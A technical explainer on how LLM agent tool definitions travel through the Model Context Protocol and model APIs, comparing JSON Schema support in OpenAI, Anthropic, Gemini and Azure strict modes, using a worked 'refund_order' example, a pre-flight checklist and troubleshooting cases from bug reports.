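# LLM agents and tool descriptions that do not fit the function-calling schema

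## How a tool definition reaches the model, and the ways it can fail to fit

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using other software. Each piece of software the model can use is a tool, such as a weather lookup, a database query or a payment. The model produces only text, so it cannot run tools itself. It writes a call, which names a tool and gives values for the tool's parameters, and the program around the model runs the tool and returns the result. To write the call, the model needs a tool definition, which has three parts: a name, a prose description of what the tool does and when to use it, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the parameters, their types and limits, and which ones are required.

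Tool definitions reach models through two technologies, function calling and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Function calling is a feature of the APIs through which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models. An application sends its tool definitions along with the conversation and gets back either ordinary text or a tool name with arguments for the application to execute. MCP, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, handles the earlier step of getting definitions to the application. A tool server, which is a program that offers tools, lists them to any client, meaning the software around the model that fetches definitions and carries out calls. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) traces the design to a 2019 Google framework in which one dialogue model could handle services absent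 from its training by reading descriptions of them. Part of MCP's appeal is that it reduces integration work: three applications that each use three services need nine custom integrations, but only six connections to a shared protocol. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of the Python and JavaScript kits for MCP servers at over 20 million a week. However, a server's author writes a single definition of each tool for all clients and cannot know which model API will receive it.

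### One tool, described twice

Take a shop whose support agent has a tool named `refund_order`. A developer in a hurry might define it with a line of prose:

> Refunds an order. Give the order id or the customer's email, and an amount if partial.

OpenAI recommends an "intern test" for tool descriptions: could a person use the function correctly given only what the model gets? Here, an intern would have to ask whether the caller may give both the id and the email, whether the amount is in pounds or pence, and what the parameters are called.

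An input schema can settle most of this. Developers write it in JSON Schema, the standard language for describing data in JSON, a text format that sets out objects as pairs of names and values. A formal version of `refund_order` might have this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Order number, e.g. A-1042"
    },
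    "customer_email": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Email address on the order"
    },
    "amount": {
      "type": "number",
      "description": "Partial refund in pounds, e.g. 12.50. Leave out to refund the whole order."
    }
  },
  "oneOf": [
    { "required": ["order_id"] },
    { "required": ["customer_email"] }
  ],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A handful of keywords does nearly all the work in schemas like this one.

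| Keyword | Effect | In `refund_order` |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | Fixes the kind of value: string, number, object and so on | `amount` must be a number |
| `properties` | Lists the named parameters, each with a schema of its own | Three parameters |
| `required` | Lists the names that must be present | One name in each `oneOf` branch |
| `enum` | Limits a value to a fixed list | Would suit a refund reason, such as "damaged" or "late" |
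| `anyOf` | At least one of several schemas must match | Would let a caller give both id and email |
| `oneOf` | Exactly one of several schemas must match | Id or email, never both |
| `$ref` | Points to a schema defined elsewhere | Could point to a shared definition of a money amount |
| `additionalProperties` | Governs names missing from `properties`; `false` forbids them | Rules out `orderId` |

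The `oneOf` accepts a call only if it matches exactly one branch. A call with only an order id matches the branch that requires `order_id` and fails the other, so it is valid. A call with both identifiers matches both branches, and a call with neither matches none, so a validator rejects both calls. JSON Schema's maintainers recommend `anyOf` where possible, because `oneOf` makes the validator check every branch.

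JSON Schema is permissive by default. Its *object* reference explains that parameters are optional unless `required` lists them, and unknown names are valid unless `additionalProperties` forbids them. A schema that only lists its properties accepts an empty object. But `additionalProperties` can also make a schema too strict, because it recognises only the properties declared in the same subschema. If the developer had moved `order_id` and `customer_email` into the `oneOf` branches and left `"additionalProperties": false` at the outer level, the schema would still be valid JSON Schema, but no call could satisfy it.

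### From the tool server to the model and back

The journey starts when the client sends the server a `tools/list` message. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification, the server answers with an entry for each tool. The one for `refund_order` looks like this, with the schema shortened:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refunds an order, in full or in part.",
  "inputSchema": { "type": "object", "...": "..." }
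}
```

A model API will not take the entry in that form. The client has to rewrite it, and for OpenAI's Responses API the result is:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refunds an order, in full or in part.",
  "parameters": { "type": "object", "...": "..." },
  "strict": true
}
```

The tool definition in Anthropic's *Define tools* has the same three parts, with the schema under `input_schema`. The rewriting can be short. An example client in Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK (V2)* copies the name, renames `inputSchema` to `input_schema`, and uses an empty string if the server gave no description. Model Context Protocol's *Build your first client* says that the three fields "map one-to-one" onto the tool definition of every tool-calling API.

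However, the formats differ in what the schema may contain. The last line of the OpenAI form turns on strict mode, which guarantees that arguments match the schema, provided the schema stays within the API's supported subset of JSON Schema. In strict mode, `required` must list every property. `refund_order` has an optional amount and two alternative identifiers, so OpenAI would reject the faithful copy above. MCP accepts the same schema because the July revision of Model Context Protocol (2026) allows any JSON Schema 2020-12 keyword in `inputSchema`.

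Once the API accepts the definitions, it turns them into text for the model. OpenAI injects them into the system message, the instructions that precede the user's words, in a syntax it has trained the model on, and bills them as input tokens. Anthropic's API builds a system prompt that begins with a sentence announcing the tools and some formatting instructions, followed by the definitions and then the developer's own prompt. A validator uses the schema to accept or reject arguments, but the model interprets both the schema and the description as text, much as it does any other instruction. Hasan and colleagues make a similar point when they treat a tool description as both a requirements specification and a prompt.

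Suppose a customer now writes, "Please send me £20 back on order A-1042." The model replies with a tool name and arguments, and the client turns them into a `tools/call` message (real requests also carry some protocol metadata):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 20 }
  }
}
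```

The client may check the arguments and ask the user to confirm before it sends the call, but MCP requires the server to validate them regardless. The MCP client guide gives the example of a weather tool whose `state` parameter takes two letters. If the caller sends "California", the server's software rejects the call before any of the tool's own code runs and returns a message that the string is too long. The message arrives as an ordinary tool result with an error flag, so the model can read it and try again. A call to a tool that does not exist instead produces a protocol error, which a model is less likely to recover from, according to the specification.

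If the arguments pass validation, the tool runs, and the client adds the result to the conversation for the model to use in its answer. The model never sees the tool's code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool as a pair (*D*, *C*), where *D* is the definition and *C* is the code. The model plans from *D*, and the server executes *C*. MCP has no built-in way to check that the two match.

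### Three ways for a call to fail

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) separate three failures that evaluations often group together. An interface error is a call whose arguments break the tool's input contract, such as `{"orderId": "A-1042"}` or an amount of "twenty". An execution failure is a call that fits the schema but cannot run in the current state, for example because order A-1042 does not exist or the shop has already refunded it. A semantic error is a call that fits the schema but is wrong or useless for the task. If the customer asks for £20 and the model leaves out `amount`, the shop refunds the whole order, and no software reports an error because the call fits the schema.

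These errors also differ in how they can be detected. A validator can catch an interface error using only the schema and the arguments, and an execution failure is usually apparent when the tool runs. Detecting a semantic error requires knowing what the user wanted. To count semantic errors, Sigdel and Baral wrote out acceptable sequences of calls for each test task and marked any valid call that fit none of them.

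Whether a mistake counts as an interface error depends on how much the schema specifies. If `refund_order` has the schema `{"type": "object"}`, which accepts any object, the misspelt `orderId` is no longer an interface error. The call reaches the tool's code, which may crash, or may ignore the unknown name and do something else. A drop in interface errors can therefore mean that the model has improved or that someone has loosened the schema.

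### Five kinds of mismatch

A definition can fail to fit the model API, the model's need for information, or the tool itself.

| Mismatch | Example with `refund_order` | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| No schema | The server supplies the line of prose and `{"type": "object"}` | The request goes through and the model guesses the parameter names |
| Invalid schema | `"required": "order_id"`, a bare string where JSON Schema takes a list | Software that checks the schema rejects it |
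| Valid schema outside the API's supported subset | `amount` is optional, which OpenAI's strict mode does not allow | The API rejects the request, or accepts it without strict mode's guarantee |
| Accepted schema that says too little | `amount` is a number with no unit | The model sends 20 for £20 and the tool refunds 20 pence |
| Schema that contradicts the tool | The code ignores `amount` | The customer asks for £20 and gets the price of the whole order |

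An invalid schema, or one outside the supported subset, will normally stop the request before the model writes anything. This is annoying but safe, and the developer gets an error message to work from. OpenAI rejects the whole request, so one bad definition can block the good ones sent with it. The other three mismatches are dangerous for a tool that moves money, because the API accepts the definition, the arguments pass validation, and the wrong action goes ahead.

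Mismatches that should stop a request sometimes do not. If a developer leaves `strict` unset in OpenAI's Responses API, the API tries to convert the schema to fit strict mode. If it can't, it falls back to what OpenAI calls best-effort function calling, which avoids the error but doesn't guarantee that the model's arguments will match the schema. Invalid schemas also get through because people skip the checks. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires both clients and servers to validate schemas, yet *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists invalid schema specifications among the faults of MCP servers, along with tools that fail to validate their inputs.

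MCP formally rules out a missing schema, since `inputSchema` must be a valid schema object and may not be null. But `{"type": "object"}` meets that requirement without describing any parameters. A developer who has only a prose description can therefore comply with the protocol and still leave the model to invent every parameter name.

Definitions that give too little information are harder to spot because the schema may look complete. Anthropic's documentation contrasts two versions of a stock-price tool with the same single parameter, `ticker`. One description has five sentences on what the tool returns, when to use it and which exchanges it covers; the other is just "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The API accepts both. Hasan and colleagues give an illustrative scenario, built around two real descriptions, in which a Yahoo Finance tool's description called for either a period or "start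 and end", without naming those as parameters or giving a date format. Asked about events around last March, the model used the period parameter and fetched several years of prices. When a forked version of the server named `start_date` and `end_date` and gave the format, the model requested only the dates it needed. The scenario comes without counts, so it explains how the problem arises better than it shows how often. Some tools have no description at all. Shi and colleagues examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python and found that 2,170 of the tools, or 11.3%, lacked one. They suspect that some developers do not realise that the Python kit takes the description from a comment in the code and leaves it blank if there is none.

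The same study is the main evidence on definitions that contradict the tool. Shi and colleagues count a tool as inconsistent if its code does something other than what the definition says, or has effects that the definition doesn't disclose. One tool in their collection was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code queried exchange rates. Another tool placed orders on a cryptocurrency exchange. Its definition said the user would have to approve each order first, but its code submitted the order directly. They flagged 1,907 tools, 9.93% of the total, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

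A language model made those judgements, so the figure depends on its accuracy. When the researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand, they found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. The misses matter more because far more tools were unflagged. Applying those error rates to the 17,030 tools that had a description to check gives an estimate of roughly 2,200 inconsistent tools, rather than 1,907. However, the count includes descriptions such as "Process some data", which are too vague to contradict anything and belong with the definitions that give too little information.

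## Checking a tool definition against the protocol and each model API

A developer can catch two of these mismatches before giving the tool to a model: an invalid schema and a valid schema outside the subset that the API supports. Catching both requires checking the schema against MCP and against each model API that clients might use, because a schema can pass the MCP check and fail an API's. Providers revise these rules, so each rule below is dated.

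### What MCP requires

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires `inputSchema` to be a JSON Schema object whose top-level `type` is `"object"`, because arguments always arrive as named values. MCP defaults to the 2020-12 dialect (version) of JSON Schema unless the schema names another in a `$schema` field.

*Establish JSON Schema 2020-12 as Default Dialect for MCP* (Hungerford, 2025) is SEP-1613, a formal proposal to change MCP. Developers had been split between 2020-12 and an older dialect, draft-07, so a client and a server could get different results when validating the same schema. Simple schemas work in both, but some keywords changed. In draft-07, the shop could use `dependencies` to require a refund reason whenever the call gives an amount. 2020-12 uses `dependentRequired` instead, and a validator may ignore the old keyword without warning. A server that still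 relies on draft-07 should declare it in `$schema`.

A tool without parameters, such as one that lists the shop's refund reasons, still needs a schema. MCP recommends this one, which accepts only an empty object:

```json
{ "type": "object", "additionalProperties": false }
```

The specification also permits the looser `{"type": "object"}`. Hungerford's proposal listed two more forms, `true` and `{}`. Neither declares an object type, and the 2026 specification no longer lists them.

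The protocol recommends but does not require that tool names have 1 to 128 characters, drawn from unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. A name only has to be unique within its server, so a client connected to two shops' servers may find two tools called `refund_order` and should add a prefix to tell them apart.

The optional field `x-mcp-header` can cause a client to drop a tool from its list. Adding the field to a parameter makes the client copy the parameter's value into an HTTP header, so that network equipment can route the request without reading its body. MCP allows this for strings, integers and booleans, but not for the type `number`. If the shop marked `amount` this way, clients connecting over HTTP would have to leave `refund_order` out of the tool list, and the model would not receive its definition. Clients should log a warning when they exclude a tool, so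 the client's log may explain why one is missing.

### How SEP-2106 widened the gap

Before July 2026, the formal version of `refund_order` did not fit MCP's own definition of an input schema. That definition, written in the programming language TypeScript, named only three fields:

```typescript
inputSchema: {
  type: "object";
  properties?: { [key: string]: object };
  required?: string[];
};
```

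McBride and Hungerford (2026), in *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12*, replaced it with a definition that admits any further keyword:

```typescript
inputSchema: {
  $schema?: string;
  type: "object";
  [key: string]: unknown;
};
```

The motivating example in this proposal, SEP-2106, resembles `refund_order`. It is a tool that finds a resource by ID or by name and uses `oneOf` to separate the two cases. McBride and Hungerford also point to OpenAPI, a standard for describing web APIs. It started with its own variant of JSON Schema and later adopted the full 2020-12 dialect, accepting some breaking changes so that ordinary JSON Schema tools would work.

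The old definition restricted only the top level of the schema, so the schema for `amount` could already have used `anyOf`. SEP-2106 loosened the rules for the top level, where the model APIs accept the least. OpenAI's strict mode forbids `anyOf` there. Anthropic's forbids `anyOf` in the same object as `type`, which MCP requires at the top level. A schema can therefore be valid under the new specification but rejected by both strict modes. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the loosening as a minor change, which is reasonable for traffic between clients and servers but understates the effect on clients that forward schemas to a model API.

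SEP-2106 allows a top-level `additionalProperties`, which both strict modes require but the old definition, read literally, had no place for. However, setting it to `false` in the proposal's example would make every call fail, because the example declares `id` and `name` inside its `oneOf` branches rather than at the top level.

Old and new software will coexist for some time. McBride and Hungerford give this compatibility table, in which structured results are the JSON data that a tool returns:

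| | New client | Old client |
|---|---|---|
| **New server** | Fully compatible | Compatible only if structured results are objects; lists and single values may break |
| **Old server** | Fully compatible | Unchanged |

The table covers results, but according to the proposal's text, an old client may also fail on an input schema with keywords beyond the original three. For results, the proposal addresses the problem by requiring a server that returns a list or a single value to send it as text too. It has no equivalent for input schemas, so a tool author who needs to support old clients has to leave out the new keywords.

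Full JSON Schema also brings security risks. A `$ref` can point to a web address, and software that fetched every such address could be tricked into contacting a private internal server. Under SEP-2106, software must not fetch these references automatically and should reject a schema that depends on an unresolved one. A shared definition of a money amount should therefore sit inside the schema, under `$defs`. Software should also limit a schema's depth, size or validation time, because some combinations of keywords are very slow to check.

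### OpenAI

What OpenAI accepts depends on the `strict` setting and on which API the client uses. The Responses API is the newer one, and Chat Completions is the older. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives these rules as of November 2026:

| `strict` | Responses API | Chat Completions |
|---|---|---|
| `true` | Rejects a schema that breaks the rules | Rejects a schema that breaks the rules |
| Not set | Tries to convert the schema, then falls back to best effort | Best effort |
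| `false` | Best effort | Best effort |

The middle row matters when a developer moves from one API to the other. Tool users now often have to do this because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol support tool calling only through the Responses API. A definition that omits `strict` may gain a guarantee in the move. When the Responses API falls back to best effort, it reports the tool with `strict: false`, so a client can check whether the guarantee applies. OpenAI recommends always turning strict mode on, but even then, if a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn, those calls lose the guarantee.

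A strict schema must list every property in `required` and set `additionalProperties` to `false` on every object. Developers can imitate an optional parameter by allowing it to be `null`. The top level must be an object without `anyOf`, although nested schemas can use it.

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lists the rest of the subset, also as of November 2026. The subset includes `enum`, `$defs`, recursive schemas (schemas that refer to themselves), regular-expression patterns, a short list of string formats such as `email` and `date`, minimum and maximum values for numbers, and limits on list length. It excludes `allOf`, `not`, `if`/`then`/`else`, `dependentRequired` and `dependentSchemas`. `oneOf` is not listed as either supported or unsupported, so a developer should assume it will fail until a test shows otherwise.

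The size limits are generous:

- 5,000 properties and 10 levels of nesting
- 120,000 characters across all property names, definition names, `enum` values and fixed values
- 1,000 `enum` values in total, with a cap of 15,000 characters on any single string `enum` that has more than 250 values

OpenAI had the same limits in August 2026. Few hand-written tools will approach them, but a schema generated from a large product catalogue could, for instance by listing every product code in an `enum`.

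OpenAI also offers custom tools, which need only a name and a description. They have no input schema, and the model sends back a single string. The shop could register its one-line prose version of `refund_order` this way and receive something like "A-1042, 20 pounds". This avoids the schema mismatch, but the shop's own code would have to parse the string into the fields that a schema would have defined. A developer can restrict the string with a regular expression or a formal grammar, though OpenAI may reject a grammar that is too complex.

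### Anthropic

In Anthropic's API, developers turn on strict mode separately for each tool. *Strict tool use*, as of June 2026, warns that without strict mode the model might omit a required parameter or send the text `"2"` where the schema requires the number 2. Unlike OpenAI's strict mode, Anthropic's permits optional parameters.

The list of supported keywords is different too. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the rules as of December 2026, and the table compares them with OpenAI's:

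| Schema feature | OpenAI strict mode | Anthropic strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Optional parameters | No; allow `null` instead | Yes, within a limit |
| `"additionalProperties": false` on every object | Required | Required |
| `anyOf` at the top level | No | No, because `type` is there too |
| `anyOf` inside a parameter | Yes | Yes, if `type` and `properties` are not beside it |
| `oneOf` | Not listed | No |
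| `allOf` | No | Yes, with restrictions |
| Minimum and maximum numbers | Yes | No |
| Minimum list length | Yes | Only 0 or 1 |
| Recursive schemas | Yes | No |

Each API accepts some schema keywords that the other rejects. If the shop capped refunds by adding `"maximum": 500` to `amount`, OpenAI would accept the keyword and Anthropic would return an error. Anthropic would accept `allOf`, which OpenAI rejects. A server author who wants one schema for both has to use only what both APIs accept, or rely on the client to rewrite the schema for each API.

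Anthropic also limits the total complexity of a request, so whether a definition is accepted can depend on the other tools sent with it. A request may have at most 20 strict tools. Across all their schemas, it may have at most 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type. The formal `refund_order` has no top-level `required` list, so all three of its parameters count as optional. Ignoring its `oneOf`, eight such tools would reach the limit of 24, and a ninth would cause an error. Making the parameters nullable to meet OpenAI's requirements lowers the maximum to five tools, because each nullable parameter accepts two types and so counts toward the limit of 16.

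A request can meet all of those limits and still fail. Anthropic compiles the schemas into a grammar and returns the error "Schema is too complex for compilation" if the grammar is too large. Anthropic does not publish the size limit, so a developer can find it only by testing the full set of tools together. Compilation also has a time limit of 180 seconds.

Some problems produce no error. In strict mode, the model can send only the parameter names that the schema lists. Suppose the shop adds `"additionalProperties": false` to the prose version of `refund_order`, whose schema is just `{"type": "object"}`, to satisfy the rules. Anthropic would accept the tool, but the model could call it only with an empty object, so no call could identify the order to refund. Strict mode also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of `enum` values. If the list of refund reasons contains "Arrived late", the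 model might send "Arrived Late", and a server that compares the text exactly would reject it.

The rules for tools without strict mode are less clear. Developers have reported that Anthropic's API rejects any tool with `oneOf`, `anyOf` or `allOf` at the top level of its schema, strict or not. Neither of the two Anthropic guides lists such a ban for non-strict tools. The report is worth testing before a release, because the ban would affect the schemas that SEP-2106 made legal.

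### Gemini and Azure

Google's rules are the hardest to determine. *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes tools for Google's newer Interactions API in a format close to OpenAI's, with a name, a description and a `parameters` schema. Its examples give every parameter a `type` and use only simple keywords such as `properties`, `required` and `items`. A definition in that style is the safest choice for Gemini.

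In 2025, Google's older API, generateContent, had more specific rules. A tool could describe its parameters in one of two fields, but not both. The `parameters` field took Google's own schema format, based on a subset of OpenAPI, which required a `type` for each parameter and did not include `oneOf`. The `parametersJsonSchema` field took ordinary JSON Schema. On Google Cloud, a schema with `anyOf` could have no other fields beside it, not even a description. The Interactions API may treat these cases differently, so they need to be tested in late 2026.

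dottxt, a company with its own system for constraining model output, publishes a comparison in which Gemini lacks `if`/`then`/`else`, `dependentRequired`, `dependentSchemas` and recursive schemas. The company has an interest in making its rivals look limited, but its entries for OpenAI and Anthropic on recursion match those companies' own documentation. It found no documented limit on how deeply a Gemini schema may be nested. That doesn't mean there is no limit. On Google's developer forum, Arun_Mani, in *Please document allowed schema complexity*, asked the company to publish its rules and supplied a schema that caused an error with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

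Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure AI Foundry, and the limits there can be much lower. According to *How to use Structured Outputs with Azure OpenAI LLMs*, a third-party guide from September 2025, Azure shared OpenAI's rules on required fields and `additionalProperties` but had its own size limits:

| Limit | OpenAI, November 2026 | Azure, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total properties | 5,000 | 100 |
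| Levels of nesting | 10 | 5 |
| Characters in names and fixed values | 120,000 | 15,000 |
| Total `enum` values | 1,000 | 500 |

The Azure figures are more than a year old, and Microsoft may have raised them since. Until a developer confirms the current values, it is safer to design for the lower numbers. A schema with 150 properties could work in tests against OpenAI and then fail when a customer runs the same model through Azure.

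### The results for `refund_order`

The formal schema for `refund_order` has three optional parameters, a top-level `oneOf` and `"additionalProperties": false`. Under the rules above, it fares as follows:

| Destination | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 revision | Accepted | Any 2020-12 keyword may accompany `"type": "object"` |
| MCP client from before that revision | May be rejected | The old definition has no `oneOf` |
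| OpenAI, `strict: true` (November 2026) | Rejected | `required` does not list every parameter |
| OpenAI Responses API, `strict` not set (November 2026) | Probably downgraded to best effort | Strict mode allows no `anyOf` at the top level to replace the `oneOf` |
| OpenAI Chat Completions, `strict` not set (November 2026) | Probably accepted, without a guarantee | This API is non-strict by default |
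| Anthropic, strict (December 2026) | Rejected | `oneOf` is unsupported |
| Anthropic, not strict (December 2026) | Unclear | The guides list no ban, but developers have reported one |
| Gemini, `parameters` field (2025) | Probably rejected | Google's schema format had no `oneOf` |
| Gemini, `parametersJsonSchema` field (2025) | Probably accepted | The field took ordinary JSON Schema |
| Azure, strict (September 2025) | Rejected | `required` does not list every parameter |

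The word "probably" marks results that follow from the published rules but that the provider doesn't explicitly state. OpenAI, for example, doesn't explain what its automatic conversion can change, and its list of schema limits applies only to strict mode.

The `oneOf` causes most of the problems. Without it, Anthropic's strict mode would accept the schema with no further changes, while OpenAI's would still reject the optional parameters. But removing `oneOf` would allow calls with both identifiers or with neither, and the tool's own code would have to catch those cases.

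A downgrade is easier to miss than a rejection because the request succeeds and most calls may look correct. The model might then give both an order number and an email address that belong to different orders. The server will reject that call if it validates its inputs, as MCP requires. Otherwise, it may refund the wrong order.

### A pre-flight checklist

1. Validate the schema itself against the 2020-12 dialect, or against the one it names in `$schema`, and confirm that its top-level `type` is `"object"`.
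2. Run a few sample calls through a validator. For `refund_order`, an order number alone should pass, while an empty object or both identifiers together should fail. This also exposes a schema that no call can satisfy.
3. Move any definition that `$ref` fetches from the web into `$defs`.
4. Look for `oneOf`, `anyOf`, `allOf` and conditional keywords at the top level, and check each one against every API and any older MCP clients.
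5. For strict mode, confirm that every object lists its properties and sets `additionalProperties` to `false`. For OpenAI and Azure, also confirm that `required` names every property.
6. For Anthropic, add up the optional and multi-type parameters across all the strict tools in the request.
7. Set `strict` explicitly. If a client leaves it out of a Responses API request, read the value that comes back.
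8. Send each definition to each API on its own, then send the full set together. Record the date, the API and the model, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

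## Tracing a failed or wrong call back to the tool definition

A tool definition passes from the server to the client, then to the model API and the model, and it can cause trouble at any stage. The symptom is the first clue to which stage is responsible. Most of the cases below come from users' bug reports from 2025 and 2026. Each report shows a failure with one combination of software, and the developers may have fixed it since.

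| Symptom | Typical error text | Usual cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails, even "hello" | "Invalid schema for function" or "Unable to submit request" | The API rejects one definition, and the whole request with it | Disable the server and send "hello" again |
| One API rejects a tool that another accepts | "object schema missing properties" | The APIs accept different schemas | Send the definition alone to both APIs |
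| The tool is missing from the list | "can't resolve reference", or none | The server never offered the tool, or the client discarded it | Send `tools/list` straight to the server |
| Arguments arrive in the wrong form | "expected object, received string" | The model got no type for the parameter, or the client converted the value | Read the raw `tools/call` message |
| The call succeeds and does the wrong thing | None | The definition is vague, lost a parameter on the way, or contradicts the code | Compare the arguments with the user's request and the tool's effect |

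### Every request fails

Clients often send all their tool definitions with every message, so one bad definition can block a conversation that has nothing to do with the tool. GitHub's MCP server had a pull request review tool whose `comments` parameter had `anyOf` beside other keywords. When the coding agent OpenCode passed this tool to Gemini, the API rejected every request, even when the user only typed "hello", because the schema "specified other fields alongside any_of". The only workaround was to disable the GitHub server.

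A parameter without a type can do the same. ATLALALA, in *[Bug] 400 Bad request with Gemini while using Opencode*, describes a server for the Unity game engine with an untyped parameter called `value`. Gemini rejected every message, even those unrelated to Unity, while GPT and GLM models worked. Neither the Unity console nor the server's terminal showed an error, which is normal because the API rejects the request before the model can call anything.

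The error text often includes the names of the tool and the parameter, but sometimes it gives only the tool's zero-based position in the client's request, such as `tools.24`. That position depends on the other tools in the request. Dropbox's `list_folder` tool appeared at positions 10, 24 and 88 in different sessions. Its schema used a top-level `oneOf` to accept either a folder path or a cursor to continue an earlier listing, much as `refund_order` accepts either an order number or an email address. Anthropic's API rejected it with the message "input_schema does not support oneOf, allOf, or anyOf at the top level". OpenAI's API gave a similar error for another company's server, and the message did not mention strict mode. The formal `refund_order` may therefore fail on both APIs even with strict mode off.

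Some clients hide the API's error message. In *Antigravity broken*, a thread about Google's Antigravity editor, the only visible error was "Agent execution terminated due to error." The user solved the problem by disabling a Google Docs server. The thread traces the fault to an array parameter that lacked a definition of its items, which Gemini requires.

The client can also make a definition unacceptable. aarondglover reports in *GitHub MCP Server fails in Visual Studio 2026 Insiders* that Copilot failed because the schema for `github_push_files` lacked `"additionalProperties": false` on a nested object. MCP does not require that line, but OpenAI's strict mode does, so the client had probably turned strict mode on.

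### Finding one bad tool among 25

Disabling a server shows which server is at fault but not which tool, and some errors don't identify the tool either. The field guide theorydelta cites a schema in Grafana's MCP server that caused sporadic HTTP 500 errors from Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. A developer can find the tool by repeatedly halving the list of tools and retesting.

Suppose the shop's server has 25 tools, and the faulty one, `refund_order`, is number 18. The developer sends "hello" with part of the list each time:

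| Trial | Tools sent | Result | Tools still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–12 | Works | 13–25 |
| 2 | 13–18 | Fails | 13–18 |
| 3 | 13–15 | Works | 16–18 |
| 4 | 16 | Works | 17–18 |
| 5 | 17 | Works | 18 |

In the worst case, the number of suspect tools falls from 25 to 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1, so five trials are enough to find a single bad tool. If the client has no switch for individual tools, the developer can copy its request into a script and edit the tool list there.

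If there are several bad tools, five trials will still find one of them, but fixing it won't make the full request work. The developer should then check the other 24 tools together and repeat the search if that request fails. Finding three bad tools this way could take up to 18 trials, including the checks. Finding four could take up to 24, about as many as testing all 25 tools one at a time.

Halving the tool list also fails when no single tool causes the error. For example, a request may exceed Anthropic's limit on optional parameters across all strict tools, but each half may pass on its own. The developer then has to compare the request's totals with the API's limits.

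When errors are intermittent, a group with a bad tool can pass by luck, so the developer needs to repeat the test several times before ruling out a group that passes. If the bad tool makes half of all requests fail, its group still has a 1 in 32 chance of passing five times in a row.

### One API rejects a tool that another accepts

Tools without parameters cause many of these reports. In *Empty Input Schema Breaks Copilot CLI*, IvanMurzak connected Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, to a server that used the schema MCP recommends for such tools, which has no `properties` keyword. Every prompt then failed with "object schema missing properties". In another report of the same error in Copilot CLI, GPT models failed and Claude worked. salaboy got the error in the Java framework Spring AI, with a Kubernetes tool that took no parameters. The error is therefore more likely to come from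 the model API than from any one client. A developer can confirm that the missing keyword is the cause by adding `"properties": {}`, which does not change what the schema accepts, and resending the request.

Other rejections come from a top-level type that is not `object`. In *ChatGPT api_tool ValidationError when using custom MCP*, a developer had defined a search tool's parameters as a single string instead of an object containing a string. ChatGPT failed with "Input should be 'object'". OpenAI's prompt editor listed the same tools without trouble, so a tool that appears in one product may still fail in another from the same company. The shop would make this mistake if it declared the input to `refund_order` as a plain order number.

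Sometimes the type or the whole schema is missing. In *Invalid Schema for a Function errror when passing tools*, agenticevangelist quotes an OpenAI error for a Gmail tool that required the type `object` but "got 'type: "None"'". In *CrewAI*, RobertoSannino got "None is not of type 'object', 'boolean'" for a tool that queries a Neo4j database, even though the agent framework CrewAI had listed the server's tools correctly. `None` is Python's null value, so here the API received null instead of a schema. Comparing the server's `tools/list` response with the client's request shows whether the server or the client lost the schema.

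Error messages can also help distinguish an unsupported keyword from a broken schema. Anthropic's API rejected a tool from an Oracle database server with the message that its schema "must match JSON Schema draft 2020-12", which suggests an invalid schema or an older dialect. By contrast, the Gemini error in *Gemini 3 models 400 error with different MCPs* locates the problem in the `enum` of a property called `depth` in the tenth tool, so there is no need to find the faulty tool by repeatedly halving the tool list. Claude models worked with the same servers.

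A definition can work in one function-calling mode and fail in another on the same API. The post *Function calling schema inconsistencies between functionCallingConfig mode ANY and AUTO* describes a schema that caused problems with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in ANY mode, which forces the model to call a function, but not in AUTO mode, which lets the model decide. A test therefore has to use the same mode as the application.

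### The tool is missing from the list

To find out whether the server or the client is responsible, the developer can send `tools/list` directly to the server with a command-line program such as curl or MCP's own Inspector. If the tool is missing from the response, the server never offered it. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* gives an example from the payment company Stripe, whose tools for handling disputes were "not available on MCP".

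If the tool is in the answer, the client probably discarded it and may have discarded other tools too. According to a reply in *Issue ZOD Validation InputSchema*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, one tool that breaks Cursor's rules makes the server's entire list fail. Cursor requires a top-level `"type": "object"`, a list of strings in `required`, and an object as the schema of each parameter. If the shop wrote `"required": "order_id"` in `refund_order`, all 25 of its tools would disappear from Cursor. JSON Schema allows `"amount": true`, which means that any amount is valid, but Cursor's rules don't.

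References can have the same effect. *Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes how OpenCode connected to the server for Stitch, Google's interface-design tool, but loaded no tools because it could not resolve the reference `#/$defs/ScreenInstance`. The same `tools/list` request sent with curl returned valid JSON. A valid response can still contain an unusable schema, so the developer has to read the returned schemas and check that each `$ref` has a target. Apollo, which makes GraphQL software, told a user in *JSON schema compatibility issues* that trouble with `$ref` was "a known limitation across the MCP ecosystem".

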